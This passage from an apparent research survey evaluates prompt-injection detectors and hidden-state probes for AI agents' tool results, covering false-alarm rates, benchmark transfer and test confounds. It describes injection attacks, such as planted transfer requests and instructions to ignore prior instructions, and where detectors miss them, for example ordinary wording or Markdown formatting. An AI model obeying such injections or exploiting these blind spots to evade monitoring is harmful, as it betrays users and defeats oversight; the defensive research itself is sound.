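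BIPIA tests models on documents instead of agents' tool calls. Each input pairs a task, such as answering a question, with an email, a table or a programming answer from Stack Overflow. The benchmark supplies attack texts to insert at the start, middle or end of the document, half for training and half for testing. Liu's main results use only the test half, with 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected inputs.

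### Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small classifiers that Meta released in April 2025. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for the larger one, says that the classifier flags a text only if the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The classifier processes up to 512 tokens at a time, so longer tool results have to be split into segments.

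The first Prompt Guard was also meant to detect text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) explain in *LlamaFirewall* that this caused too many false alarms, because the detector had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. For the second version, Meta narrowed the range of text the detector should flag, added more varied training data and introduced a penalty for fitting the harmless training examples too closely.

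Between the first and second versions, the AUROC on Meta's private test of English jailbreaks rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Liu's tests show a similar improvement on tool results. At their default thresholds, the first version flagged 31.9% of harmless AgentDojo results and the second flagged 0.6%. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection rose from 9.5% to 69.4%.

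Prompt Guard 2 is part of a larger system that Meta uses in production. Chennabasappa and colleagues also applied the detector to stored AgentDojo runs from ten language models. It cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of user tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%.

### False alarms and detection rates

The table shows Liu's results for five of the detectors. "Blocked" is the share of tasks with at least one flagged harmless result.

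| Detector | AgentDojo: flagged | AgentDojo: blocked | AgentDojo: detection | τ-bench: flagged | τ-bench: blocked | τ-bench: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% |
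| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% |

The "flagged" and "blocked" columns use each detector's default threshold of 0.5, but the "detection" columns use the threshold for 1% false alarms. No single setting of PIGuard therefore produces all the results in its row. It caught 73.1% of the injected AgentDojo results at the default threshold, but only 2.1% at the much stricter threshold for 1% false alarms. Horizon-Labs, by contrast, flagged no harmless AgentDojo results at the default, so its threshold for 1% false alarms must be at or below 0.5, and its detection rate at the default could be lower than 82.2%.

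Even so, the gap between the top three detectors and the bottom two is very large. JasperLS, the weakest of the fifteen, flagged 78.5% of harmless results on AgentDojo and 93.1% on τ-bench, so it would block nearly every task.

This could not have been predicted from flag rates on ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of educational web pages and 1.2% of business emails. Another detector, Qualifire Sentinel, flagged 18.2% of Liu's collection of emails, web pages and software documentation, but only 0.9% of harmless AgentDojo results and none on τ-bench.

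### The "Password updated." message

PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00. Trigger words don't easily explain this score, because the message contains neither an instruction nor typical attack vocabulary. Liu found no instructions in the other flagged results either. The message's format is a more likely cause, because the password tool returns a record with a single field called "message", and PIGuard was trained mainly on prompts and documents.

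One experiment supports this explanation. When Liu deleted the field names from the AgentDojo results and left only the values, the share of harmless results that PIGuard flagged fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the default threshold hardly changed (73.1% before and 74.3% after). The remaining false alarms must have another cause.

A higher threshold would not solve the problem. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 39 of the 195 distinct harmless results. To meet the 1% limit, it can flag at most one, so the threshold has to rise above the scores of all the others, some of which are close to 1.00. At that threshold, PIGuard caught only 9 of the 432 injected results, although its AUROC on the same data was 0.83.

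The false alarm also comes after the bank has changed the password, because the detector screens the tool's confirmation. If the system then stops, the bill goes unpaid. If it drops the message and continues, the agent might pay the bill correctly, or it might assume that the password change failed and try again. Liu counts the task as blocked in either case, so the "blocked" figures may overstate the share of tasks that would fail in a system that only drops results.

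### From flagged results to blocked tasks

Let *F* be the false-positive rate and *n* the number of harmless tool results in a task. The detector passes one result with probability 1 − *F*. If errors are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ, and so

probability of a blocked task = 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ

AgentDojo's 97 tasks have 339 tool results, or about 3.5 each. For a detector with a 30% false-positive rate, the formula gives 1 − 0.7³·⁵, or about 71% of tasks blocked. ProtectAI v2 blocked 69.1%, close to that figure, but PIGuard blocked only 59.8% with almost the same false-positive rate.

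PIGuard's false alarms are more clustered than ProtectAI v2's. PIGuard flagged 100 results in 58 tasks, an average of 1.7 per blocked task, while ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 results in 67 tasks, an average of 1.5. A second false alarm in the same task doesn't increase the number of blocked tasks. Clustering is likely because a task often involves several results of the same kind, and a detector that flags one transaction record will probably flag the next.

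Differences in task length also lower the figure, so using the average length in the formula overstates the number of blocked tasks even if errors are independent. Suppose half of the tasks had one result and the other half had six. The average would still be 3.5, but at a 30% rate the detector would block 30% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, or 59% overall.

The formula also overestimates the share of blocked tasks on τ-bench, where tasks average 2.3 tool results. For ProtectAI v2, it predicts 92%, but the observed share is 80.3%. False alarms are less likely to cluster in the same task when they are rare. Wolf Defender flagged three AgentDojo results, each in a different task, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged two, also in different tasks.

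AgentDojo's tasks are short, and an agent that works on a large research or programming job may need far more tool results. The following table applies the formula to the average AgentDojo task, to a task with eighteen results (the most tool calls that any AgentDojo task needs) and to one with 100:

| False-positive rate | 3.5 results | 18 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
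| 1% | 3.5% | 17% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 9.5% |

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate, the usual standard in research, would block almost two-thirds of the 100-result tasks. To block no more than 5% of them, a detector could flag at most about one in 1,950 harmless results.

Real long tasks would probably be blocked somewhat less often than the table suggests, because they tend to call the same few tools repeatedly. If 100 results amount to only 20 independent chances for an error, a 1% false-alarm rate blocks 18% of tasks.

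Liu's test is too small to show which detectors are good enough for such tasks. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo results, but a sample of that size only rules out false-positive rates above about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. At 0.9%, a detector would block 59% of tasks with 100 results. Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 τ-bench results, which rules out rates above about 0.2% for that kind of result. At 0.2%, a detector would block 18% of tasks with 100 results. These limits assume that the results are independent, but many come from the same tools, so the real uncertainty is greater.

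### Which rankings carry over

An operator who chooses a detector by its benchmark score assumes that the best detector on one test will also be among the best on another. Liu checked this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen detectors that two tests rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

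| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 |
| Detection rate, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 |
| Detection rate, BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 |
| False-positive rate, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.01 means that BIPIA and AgentDojo ranked about 53 pairs of detectors in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, which is about what chance would produce. PIGuard had the highest detection rate on BIPIA, 95.1%, but came thirteenth on AgentDojo. Several detectors also performed very differently on the two agent benchmarks. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

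None of the three correlations for detection is statistically significant. This doesn't show that detection rankings never carry over, because with only fifteen detectors, a real but modest relationship could easily fail to reach significance. The threshold also depends on one or two harmless results, which adds noise to every detection rate on AgentDojo and would weaken any correlation.

The false-positive rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench agree on about five in six pairs of detectors, a significant correlation. But a detector's rate can differ widely between the two. Prismor flagged 6.5% of harmless results on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench, while PIGuard's rate fell from 29.5% to 11.0%. An operator could use one benchmark to rule out detectors that flag many harmless results, but would have to measure the actual rate on the agent's own tools. That measurement requires only past results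 known to be harmless, not examples of attacks.

Mozilla.ai's November 2025 comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, tested several detectors on BIPIA's emails and tables. Its results can mislead because the harmless examples were ordinary prompts from another dataset, so the test could not measure false alarms on tool results. The comparison concluded that PIGuard was effective against injections, as it caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. But PIGuard's precision of 79% in the email test implies that it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

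### What the detectors trained on

Liu explains the poor transfer by arguing that detectors work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs. To check this, Liu searched two detectors' published training data for text from the benchmarks.

PIGuard's data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (emails, tables and programming answers), some with attacks and some without. It includes 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and none from the test half, which is normal practice. PIGuard's detection rate falls only from 97.9% to 95.1% when the test leaves out the training half. But the same people wrote both halves, and the attacks appear in the same kinds of documents, so the high score shows that PIGuard can detect new attacks similar to those it was trained on, in similar documents.

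PIGuard's data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, but only as short prompts with a median length of 178 characters. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the τ-bench results that contained one of these 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that contained one of the nine missing from its data. Familiar attack wording apparently didn't improve detection when the surrounding text was different. But the comparison is rough because it includes only nine unfamiliar instructions, which may have been easier to detect.

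Horizon-Labs had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks. Its data includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool results. Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attack texts in these datasets, but a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases, so some overlap is possible.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) provides independent support from detectors built on language models' hidden states. Fomin combined 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text, trained a detector on all but one and tested it on the one left out. One such detector had an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a detector can do well on them just by recognizing the source. A separate classifier identified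 a text's source correctly 96.6% of the time.

Prompt Guard 2 fits Liu's explanation less well. Its documentation mentions no training on tool results, but it raised almost no false alarms on either agent benchmark and caught more than half of the injections on both. This may be because it narrowly targets attempts to override instructions. A plain record contains nothing that looks like such an attempt, while many of AgentDojo's attack texts openly tell the model to ignore what came before. The definition of an attack that a detector learns may therefore matter as much as the form of its training inputs.

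Wolf Defender's high rate on AgentDojo also calls for some caution. Its makers evaluated it on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attack texts and have not published its training data, so outsiders can't check whether that data includes those texts. Its 90.8% on τ-bench, where the attacks come from a different collection, is better evidence that it generalizes.

### Removing the formatting

If an unfamiliar format causes false alarms, an operator can change the format before the detector screens the text. Removing the field names reduced PIGuard's false alarms on AgentDojo. Liu also stripped the tables, badges and links from software projects' README files. PIGuard's false-positive rate on these files fell from 24.6% to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%.

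Sheltron accepts a tag that states where a text came from, and changing this tag made an even larger difference. When Liu tagged the τ-bench results as "tool result" instead of "other", the share of harmless results that Sheltron flagged fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. On AgentDojo, it fell from 28.6% to 10.6%.

These changes added almost no overhead, but the weak detectors remained weak. At a 1% false-positive rate on AgentDojo, removing the field names raised the share of injections PIGuard caught from 2.1% to 3.0%, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2% without them. Removing the names lowered the scores of many harmless results, but some evidently still scored as high as the attacks.

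Simpler formatting can also make attacks harder to detect. In *BrowseSafe++*, detection rates fell when web pages came as Markdown, a plain text format, even though every version contained the full injection. The rate fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for attacks that tried to change the model's role or preferences, or that advertised a tool, but by only about 4 for explicit commands to ignore previous instructions. An operator who strips formatting to reduce false alarms should therefore remeasure the detection rate afterwards.

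### Adding the user's request

None of the fifteen detectors normally receives the user's request. To test whether seeing the request would help, Liu prompted two general-purpose language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to act as judges. Each judge received the request and one tool result, and was asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Liu told the judges to ignore descriptions of procedures and ordinary requests between people. As in Google's prompted classifier, the score came from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

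| Judge | AgentDojo: detection | τ-bench: detection | BIPIA: detection | τ-bench: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

The detection rates again use the 1% threshold, and the share of blocked tasks uses the default. On AgentDojo, both judges did much better than PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 without any special training, but on τ-bench the Qwen judge was barely ahead of PIGuard. The Llama judge could not have memorized AgentDojo's test data, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark came out. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender caught more injections than the judges on both agent benchmarks. They are also more than twenty times smaller, so running them on every tool result takes far less compute.

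The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the request, because Liu did not run the judges without it. Sheltron allows a more direct test because the request is an optional input. On AgentDojo, adding the request raised Sheltron's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its detection rate at 1% false alarms from 20.1% to 9.0%. With the request, Sheltron also flagged many more harmless results at its default threshold: 26.0% instead of 10.6% on AgentDojo, and 69.7% instead of 4.4% on τ-bench. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the detector may not have been trained for it. The result shows only that a small classifier does not automatically benefit from being given the request.

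### Injections that nearly every detector missed

BIPIA groups its attacks by what they are meant to achieve, and Liu measured detection separately for each group. The injections that were hardest to detect give the model an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of these. The first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%.

The first Prompt Guard raised many false alarms on AgentDojo, but it caught 36.0% of all BIPIA injections at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 10.4% for Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 may catch fewer because its target is narrow. It isn't meant to detect an unrelated request that uses ordinary words and doesn't try to override anything.

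The detectors also differed on other groups of attacks. Some BIPIA injections change how the model answers the user's own question, for example by telling it to reverse the text of its answer. Sheltron caught 87% of these and the Qwen judge caught 1%. The judge did better than Sheltron on planted code, catching 61% to Sheltron's 16% in one of the two groups of code attacks. The question given to the judge is about actions that the user did not request, and a reversed answer is arguably still an answer to the request. A broader question might catch attacks that change the answer but raise more false alarms, and Liu did not try one.

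Missing an injected instruction to do an unrelated, harmless task does less damage than missing one to send money. The best detectors caught most injections in AgentDojo, where every attacker task is a consequential action. But detectors may miss the harmless injections because of their ordinary wording rather than their harmless goals, in which case an attacker could use the same wording to ask for something harmful.

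### Limits of the test

Both agent benchmarks use simulated tools that return tidy records, so false-positive rates in deployment will differ from Liu's. The τ-bench injections were in product names, and putting them elsewhere, such as in customer reviews, might have favored other detectors.

Replaying the correct calls doesn't account for a real agent's behavior. The agent may search twice, open the wrong file or find a shorter route, and so read different results. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that an agent with a ProtectAI detector solved 41% of AgentDojo's user tasks in attack-free runs, more than the 31% that ProtectAI v2 left unblocked in Liu's count. The two tests may have used different versions of the detector as well as different calls.

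Setting each 1% threshold on the test's own harmless results favors the detectors. On AgentDojo the threshold is also unstable, because there are so few distinct results that a few high-scoring harmless ones determine where it falls. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for the Llama judge's detection rate there runs from 26.6% to 75.2%.

The harmless results in that test are also the easier ones. They are the 195 that stayed the same when Liu filled the placeholders, so they contain no text that an outsider could have written. PIGuard flagged 20% of them but 29.5% of all 339 clean results, which implies a rate of about 42% on the clean results that do include such text. The corresponding rate for ProtectAI v2 is about 44%. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on password confirmations and account balances could therefore give more on harmless emails and reviews, where the detector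 has to distinguish a stranger's ordinary text from an injection. This problem does not arise on τ-bench, because the harmless set there includes the clean product listings.

Finally, every attack in the study is a fixed text from a public benchmark. Attackers who adapt to a particular detector are caught less often, so Liu treats the measured detection rates as upper limits. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker.

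## Probes on a model's hidden states

Each detector in Liu's study is a separate program that must process every tool result. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses numbers the agent's model has already computed. Unlike scorers fitted only to normal runs, the probes in this section learn from labeled injections. They often have AUROCs above 0.9 on new attacks, but a baseline with no access to the model can score almost as high on the same tests.

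### A weighted sum of internal numbers

A language model turns each token into a vector and updates this vector layer by layer, using information from earlier tokens. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers. The hidden state at the last token before the agent's reply can contain information about the whole conversation, including a tool result that has just arrived.

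A linear probe multiplies each number *h* in this state by a learned weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

In an invented example, a hidden state has three numbers, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and a probe has weights 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0 and a constant of −1.0. The weighted sum plus the constant is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.0, which the logistic function converts to an injection probability of 0.73. If the first number in the state were 0.5, the probability would be 0.22. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until injected examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0.

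A probe adds little computation because the model already computes the hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe adds about 4,096 multiplications per tool result, while the model performs roughly 8 billion per token. The score is also ready before the agent acts.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained such probes for eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They ran the models on AgentDojo and labeled each point where an agent was about to act. The label was positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent then obeyed it. On applications, attack wordings and system prompts all absent from the training data, the best layer's probe had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. They picked the best layer using the test data, which slightly favors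 the probes.

A probe can detect an injection even when the agent follows it. In one test, Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until the agent followed them. The existing probes for two models still had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on these attacks. However, the rewrites were not designed to lower the probes' scores.

An operator without access to the agent's hidden states could pass the conversation to a small open model and probe that model instead. A probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well on other models' conversations as probes on those models did. The operator would also have to pay to run the small model.

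### TaskTracker: before and after the data

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, TaskTracker, which compares two hidden states. The model first processes only the user's request, and then the request together with the outside data. Each time, the model also receives a fixed prompt to list the requests it is about to carry out. TaskTracker records the hidden state at the end of this prompt, before the model writes anything, and subtracts the first state from the second. A linear probe then classifies the difference.

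Hidden states vary greatly from one request to another, and the subtraction removes some of this variation. The difference reflects how the data changed the model's state. This method takes more computation than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the text again with the added prompt, although a preliminary test suggested that the prompt may be unnecessary.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on encyclopedia passages, some with an added instruction, and tested it on kinds of instruction absent from the training data, including jailbreaks and requests for code. The probe on the best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for each of six models. The AUROC fell to 0.934 on a more varied private collection of about 13,000 texts, which included long documents, code and several languages. Retraining on similar texts raised it to 0.989.

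They also tested whether the probe reacts to any question. The injected passages contained a direct request to answer a question, and the harmless ones contained the same question as part of the prose, followed by its answer. For one small model, a probe on an early layer had an AUROC of only 0.58, but a probe on a later layer reached 0.997. The later layers evidently encode the difference between a question put to the model and one that the writer asks and answers.

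Another test used a version of TaskTracker that measures the distance between the two states. The model had to summarize 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, which are full of harmless instructions. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean passages and 1.57 for injected ones. When the prompt included a strong warning to ignore instructions in the conversations, the average fell to 0.54. The score seems to reflect which instructions the model is likely to follow, but without such a warning, many harmless conversations could cause false alarms.

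### AlignSentinel: instructions that fit the task

Abdelnabi and colleagues regard any instruction in outside data as a violation, even a harmless one, so a detector should flag even a setup file that the user has asked the agent to follow. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition causes unnecessary false alarms. They sort tool results into three classes, depending on whether a result contains no instruction, an instruction that fits the user's task, or an instruction that doesn't fit it. If a user asks for shoe discounts, a result that only lists discounts belongs to the first class, one that also suggests applying them at checkout belongs to the second, and one that tells the assistant to role-play a resale scam belongs to the third.

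AlignSentinel uses the model's attention weights instead of its hidden states. These weights determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token, and every layer has many sets. AlignSentinel collects the weights that connect tokens in the tool result to tokens in the user's request. A 200-token result and a 20-token request give 4,000 pairs. The simpler version averages the weights over all pairs and passes the averages to a small neural network. The better version transforms each pair's weights before averaging, which preserves more detail.

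Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write test data for 80 invented agents in eight fields, such as shopping and teaching. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, both versions had false-positive rates of at most 1% in every field and missed at most 1% of injections. TaskTracker, retrained on the same data, had false-positive rates of 1% to 37% and missed 10% to 39% of injections. Half of the harmless results contained instructions that fit the task, and TaskTracker was not designed to let such instructions through.

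The test may not require knowledge of the user's request, though. Jia and colleagues trained a DeBERTa text classifier that received only the tool result, and it made no errors in four of the eight fields, so the injections there must have been recognizable from their wording alone. On an outside benchmark of simple text tasks, the better version of AlignSentinel flagged 0% to 6% of harmless inputs, depending on the model, and missed at most 5% of injections. None of these tests includes identical instructions that are harmless for one user and harmful for another, which would be the clearest test of the method.

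### Seven numbers that need no model

A probe may score well on a test by detecting something other than the injected instructions. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined probes on a model that reads screenshots and text from recorded browsing tasks. For injections in a visible banner, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with gibberish, keeping its position, font and color the same. The probe's AUROC for distinguishing malicious banners from gibberish ones was 0.49, about the same as guessing, so it had apparently learned to detect a banner. However, with only 20 test cases of each kind, the comparison may have missed some sensitivity to the text's meaning.

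For injections in text, Li and colleagues fitted a classifier to four numbers about the step and the prompt's length. It had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probes. One of the four numbers was the difference in length from the clean version of the same prompt, which is zero for every clean example. No deployed detector would have that number, so the classifier is not usable in practice, and its perfect score shows a flaw in the test.

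Kale and Vishwanath carried out a similar check on six open models running AgentDojo. They trained probes with the method of Dong and colleagues, which uses the other moments of attacked runs as harmless examples. Many of these come at a different stage of the conversation from the injected moments. At the start, for example, the agent has not yet called a tool, so no tool result can contain an injection. An injection also usually makes a tool result longer, but the check did not use this difference.

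The baseline receives seven numbers. Four describe the position: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool results so far, and whether the latest message is a tool result. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool result and all tool results together. Without the text or the hidden states, the baseline had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. The position numbers alone gave AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86 in applications that appeared in the training data.

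A probe could do very well on this test by using differences in position and length, without detecting injections. Testing it on held-out attacks does not rule this out, because the training and test data both contain those differences.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with harmless text at the same point in the same task. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the file. In the attacked version, the bill contains a formatted message that claims to come from the user and asks for a transfer to the attacker. One harmless version, the clean twin, contains only the ordinary bill. Another, the look-alike, keeps the formatted message and its signature, but the message only says that a planning review has moved to Friday.

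A probe for injected instructions can be tested on altered versions of an input that contains an attack. One version removes the attack. If the probe still flags it, the probe is reacting to the stage of the conversation or to something else the two versions share. Another version keeps the attack's formatting but has no injected instruction. If the probe flags that one, the formatting may be enough to trigger it. A third version contains a harmless instruction to a person, and a fourth contains the attacker's request without the formatting.

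Kale and Vishwanath then trained new probes with matched negatives, adding clean twins and look-alikes to the harmless training examples. They also added plain-text attacks and other moments from clean runs. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models at the default threshold of 0.5. "Familiar" applications appeared in the training data with different tasks, and "new" ones did not appear.

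| Text in the bill | Should be flagged | Standard probe, familiar | Matched probe, familiar | Standard probe, new | Matched probe, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill (clean twin) | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Formatted harmless notice (look-alike) | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacker's request in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

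The standard probes flagged nearly everything at these moments, including most ordinary bills. They had still learned something about injections, since they usually scored an attack higher than the clean version of the same input, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. Matched negatives raised that median to 0.98.

The matched probes also used a slightly different classifier, but that explains little of the drop in false alarms. The same classifier trained on the standard data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. Each addition to the training data mainly reduced false alarms on the type of input added. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% but left those on twins at 37%.

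The fix for formatting only partly worked on other formats. All the look-alikes in training used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath instead put harmless notices after "TODO:" or a fake system marker, the matched probes flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. Some of the detection in those applications may also depend on memorized details, because AgentDojo uses the same attacker account throughout an application.

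In new applications, the matched probes raised few false alarms but missed 42% of the plain-text attacks at the default threshold. Part of the reason is that their scores were lower overall. To compare the probes at equal strictness, Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 5% of clean twins and measured how many formatted attacks it caught in new applications:

| Model | Standard probe | Matched probe |
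|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 91% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62% | 58% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 31% |

Matched negatives helped two models a great deal and made little difference for the others. Training on three applications instead of two did not help. For four of the six models, the agent ignored most of the attacks that the matched probes missed, so those attacks would have done less harm than if the agent had followed them all.

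### What the second checks cost

Kale and Vishwanath assume the probe is the first filter in a two-stage design, so a false alarm triggers an unnecessary second check, such as a call to another language model, but does not block the task. Anthropic already uses probes on tool results in many of its products.

Kale and Vishwanath set the base rate at 1%, so a million results contain 10,000 injections. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe sends a median of 315,000 results to the second check, and the matched probe sends 74,000. At one second per result, the second check takes about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 hours with the matched probe. Since at most 10,000 of the flagged results contain injections, the standard probe flags about 31% of harmless results and the matched probe about 6.5%.

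At the base rate measured for web pages, 8 injections per million, almost every check would be a false alarm. The matched probe would still trigger about 65,000 checks per million pages, taking 18 hours, to find at most eight injections.

A stricter threshold reduces the cost. One option is to flag 1% of normal tool results from the applications used in training. The other is to flag 1% of normal results from the application where the probe will run. The table gives the median number of second checks per million results, followed by the share of successful attacks flagged, meaning attacks that the agent fell for:

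| Threshold | Probe | Familiar applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | Standard | 315,000 / 100% | 290,000 / 100% |
| Default (0.5) | Matched | 74,000 / 99% | 41,000 / 88% |
| 1% of training applications' results | Standard | 20,000 / 79% | 60,000 / 80% |
| 1% of training applications' results | Matched | 21,000 / 95% | 37,000 / 82% |
| 1% of the application's own results | Standard | 18,000 / 86% | 23,000 / 87% |
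| 1% of the application's own results | Matched | 31,000 / 94% | 21,000 / 74% |

With a threshold set on a new application's own results, the standard probe catches more successful attacks than the matched probe at a similar false alarm rate. It still scores clean twins too high, but most of them fall below the strict threshold, and most successful attacks score above it. An operator who can collect harmless results from the application may therefore gain more from using them to set the threshold than from retraining the probe.

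That advantage depends on what the application normally returns. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many checks each probe would need if a quarter of normal results contained a harmless instruction to a person, as many emails do. In new applications, the standard probe would need 54,000 checks per million results and the matched probe 33,000. They projected these figures from the test cases rather than measuring real traffic. The detection rates are also uncertain, because in familiar applications they are based on only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model.

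Probes also need to be compared with simpler filters. Kale and Vishwanath trained a text classifier that counts only words and word pairs in the latest tool result. In familiar applications, training with matched negatives reduced its false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%, so matched negatives help text filters too. In new applications, with the threshold set on the application's own results, the classifier caught 87% of successful attacks when trained with matched negatives and 99% when trained on the standard data, compared with 87% for the standard probe.

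The text classifier did much worse when its threshold was set on the training applications. With matched negatives, it caught 38% of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 82% for the matched probe. It was also worse at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean counterparts. Its good results probably depend on AgentDojo's fixed attack templates, which appear in both training and testing. It would have more trouble catching attacks that avoided those phrases.

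A flag can also trigger something cheaper than a second check. Dong and colleagues used it to insert a short warning about injections into the model's reasoning. The table compares no warning, a warning at every step, and a warning for a few steps after a flag. Each cell gives the attack success rate on difficult AgentDojo settings, followed by the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

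| Model | No warning | Always | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |

Warning these models at every step reduced the share of tasks they completed by 10 to 15 percentage points, and using the probe to decide when to warn avoided most of that loss. The probe used the default threshold, at which Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes flagged 18% to 35% of normal results in familiar applications. The warning may therefore have appeared in many harmless tasks, but an unneeded warning does far less damage than a blocked tool result.

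### Holding out whole datasets

All of Kale and Vishwanath's applications come from one benchmark, so their tests cannot show how a probe copes with text from an entirely different source. Fomin's test, which holds out one public dataset at a time, measures this. For all four models, the AUROC was lower than in the usual test on familiar datasets:

| Model | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, dataset held out |
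|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Scores on the usual test barely predict which model's probe will transfer best to unseen datasets. Results for individual datasets varied even more. When InjecAgent was held out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent injections, but the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

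False alarms also increased. On one dataset of harmless emails from the energy company Enron, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none. For an agent that reads ten such emails, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from about 8% to 85%, assuming independent errors.

Fomin tried seven standard ways to make the probes less dependent on particular datasets, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. One method removed the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the source dataset, which raised detection by 21 points on one collection of email injections but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so removing it can make detection worse.

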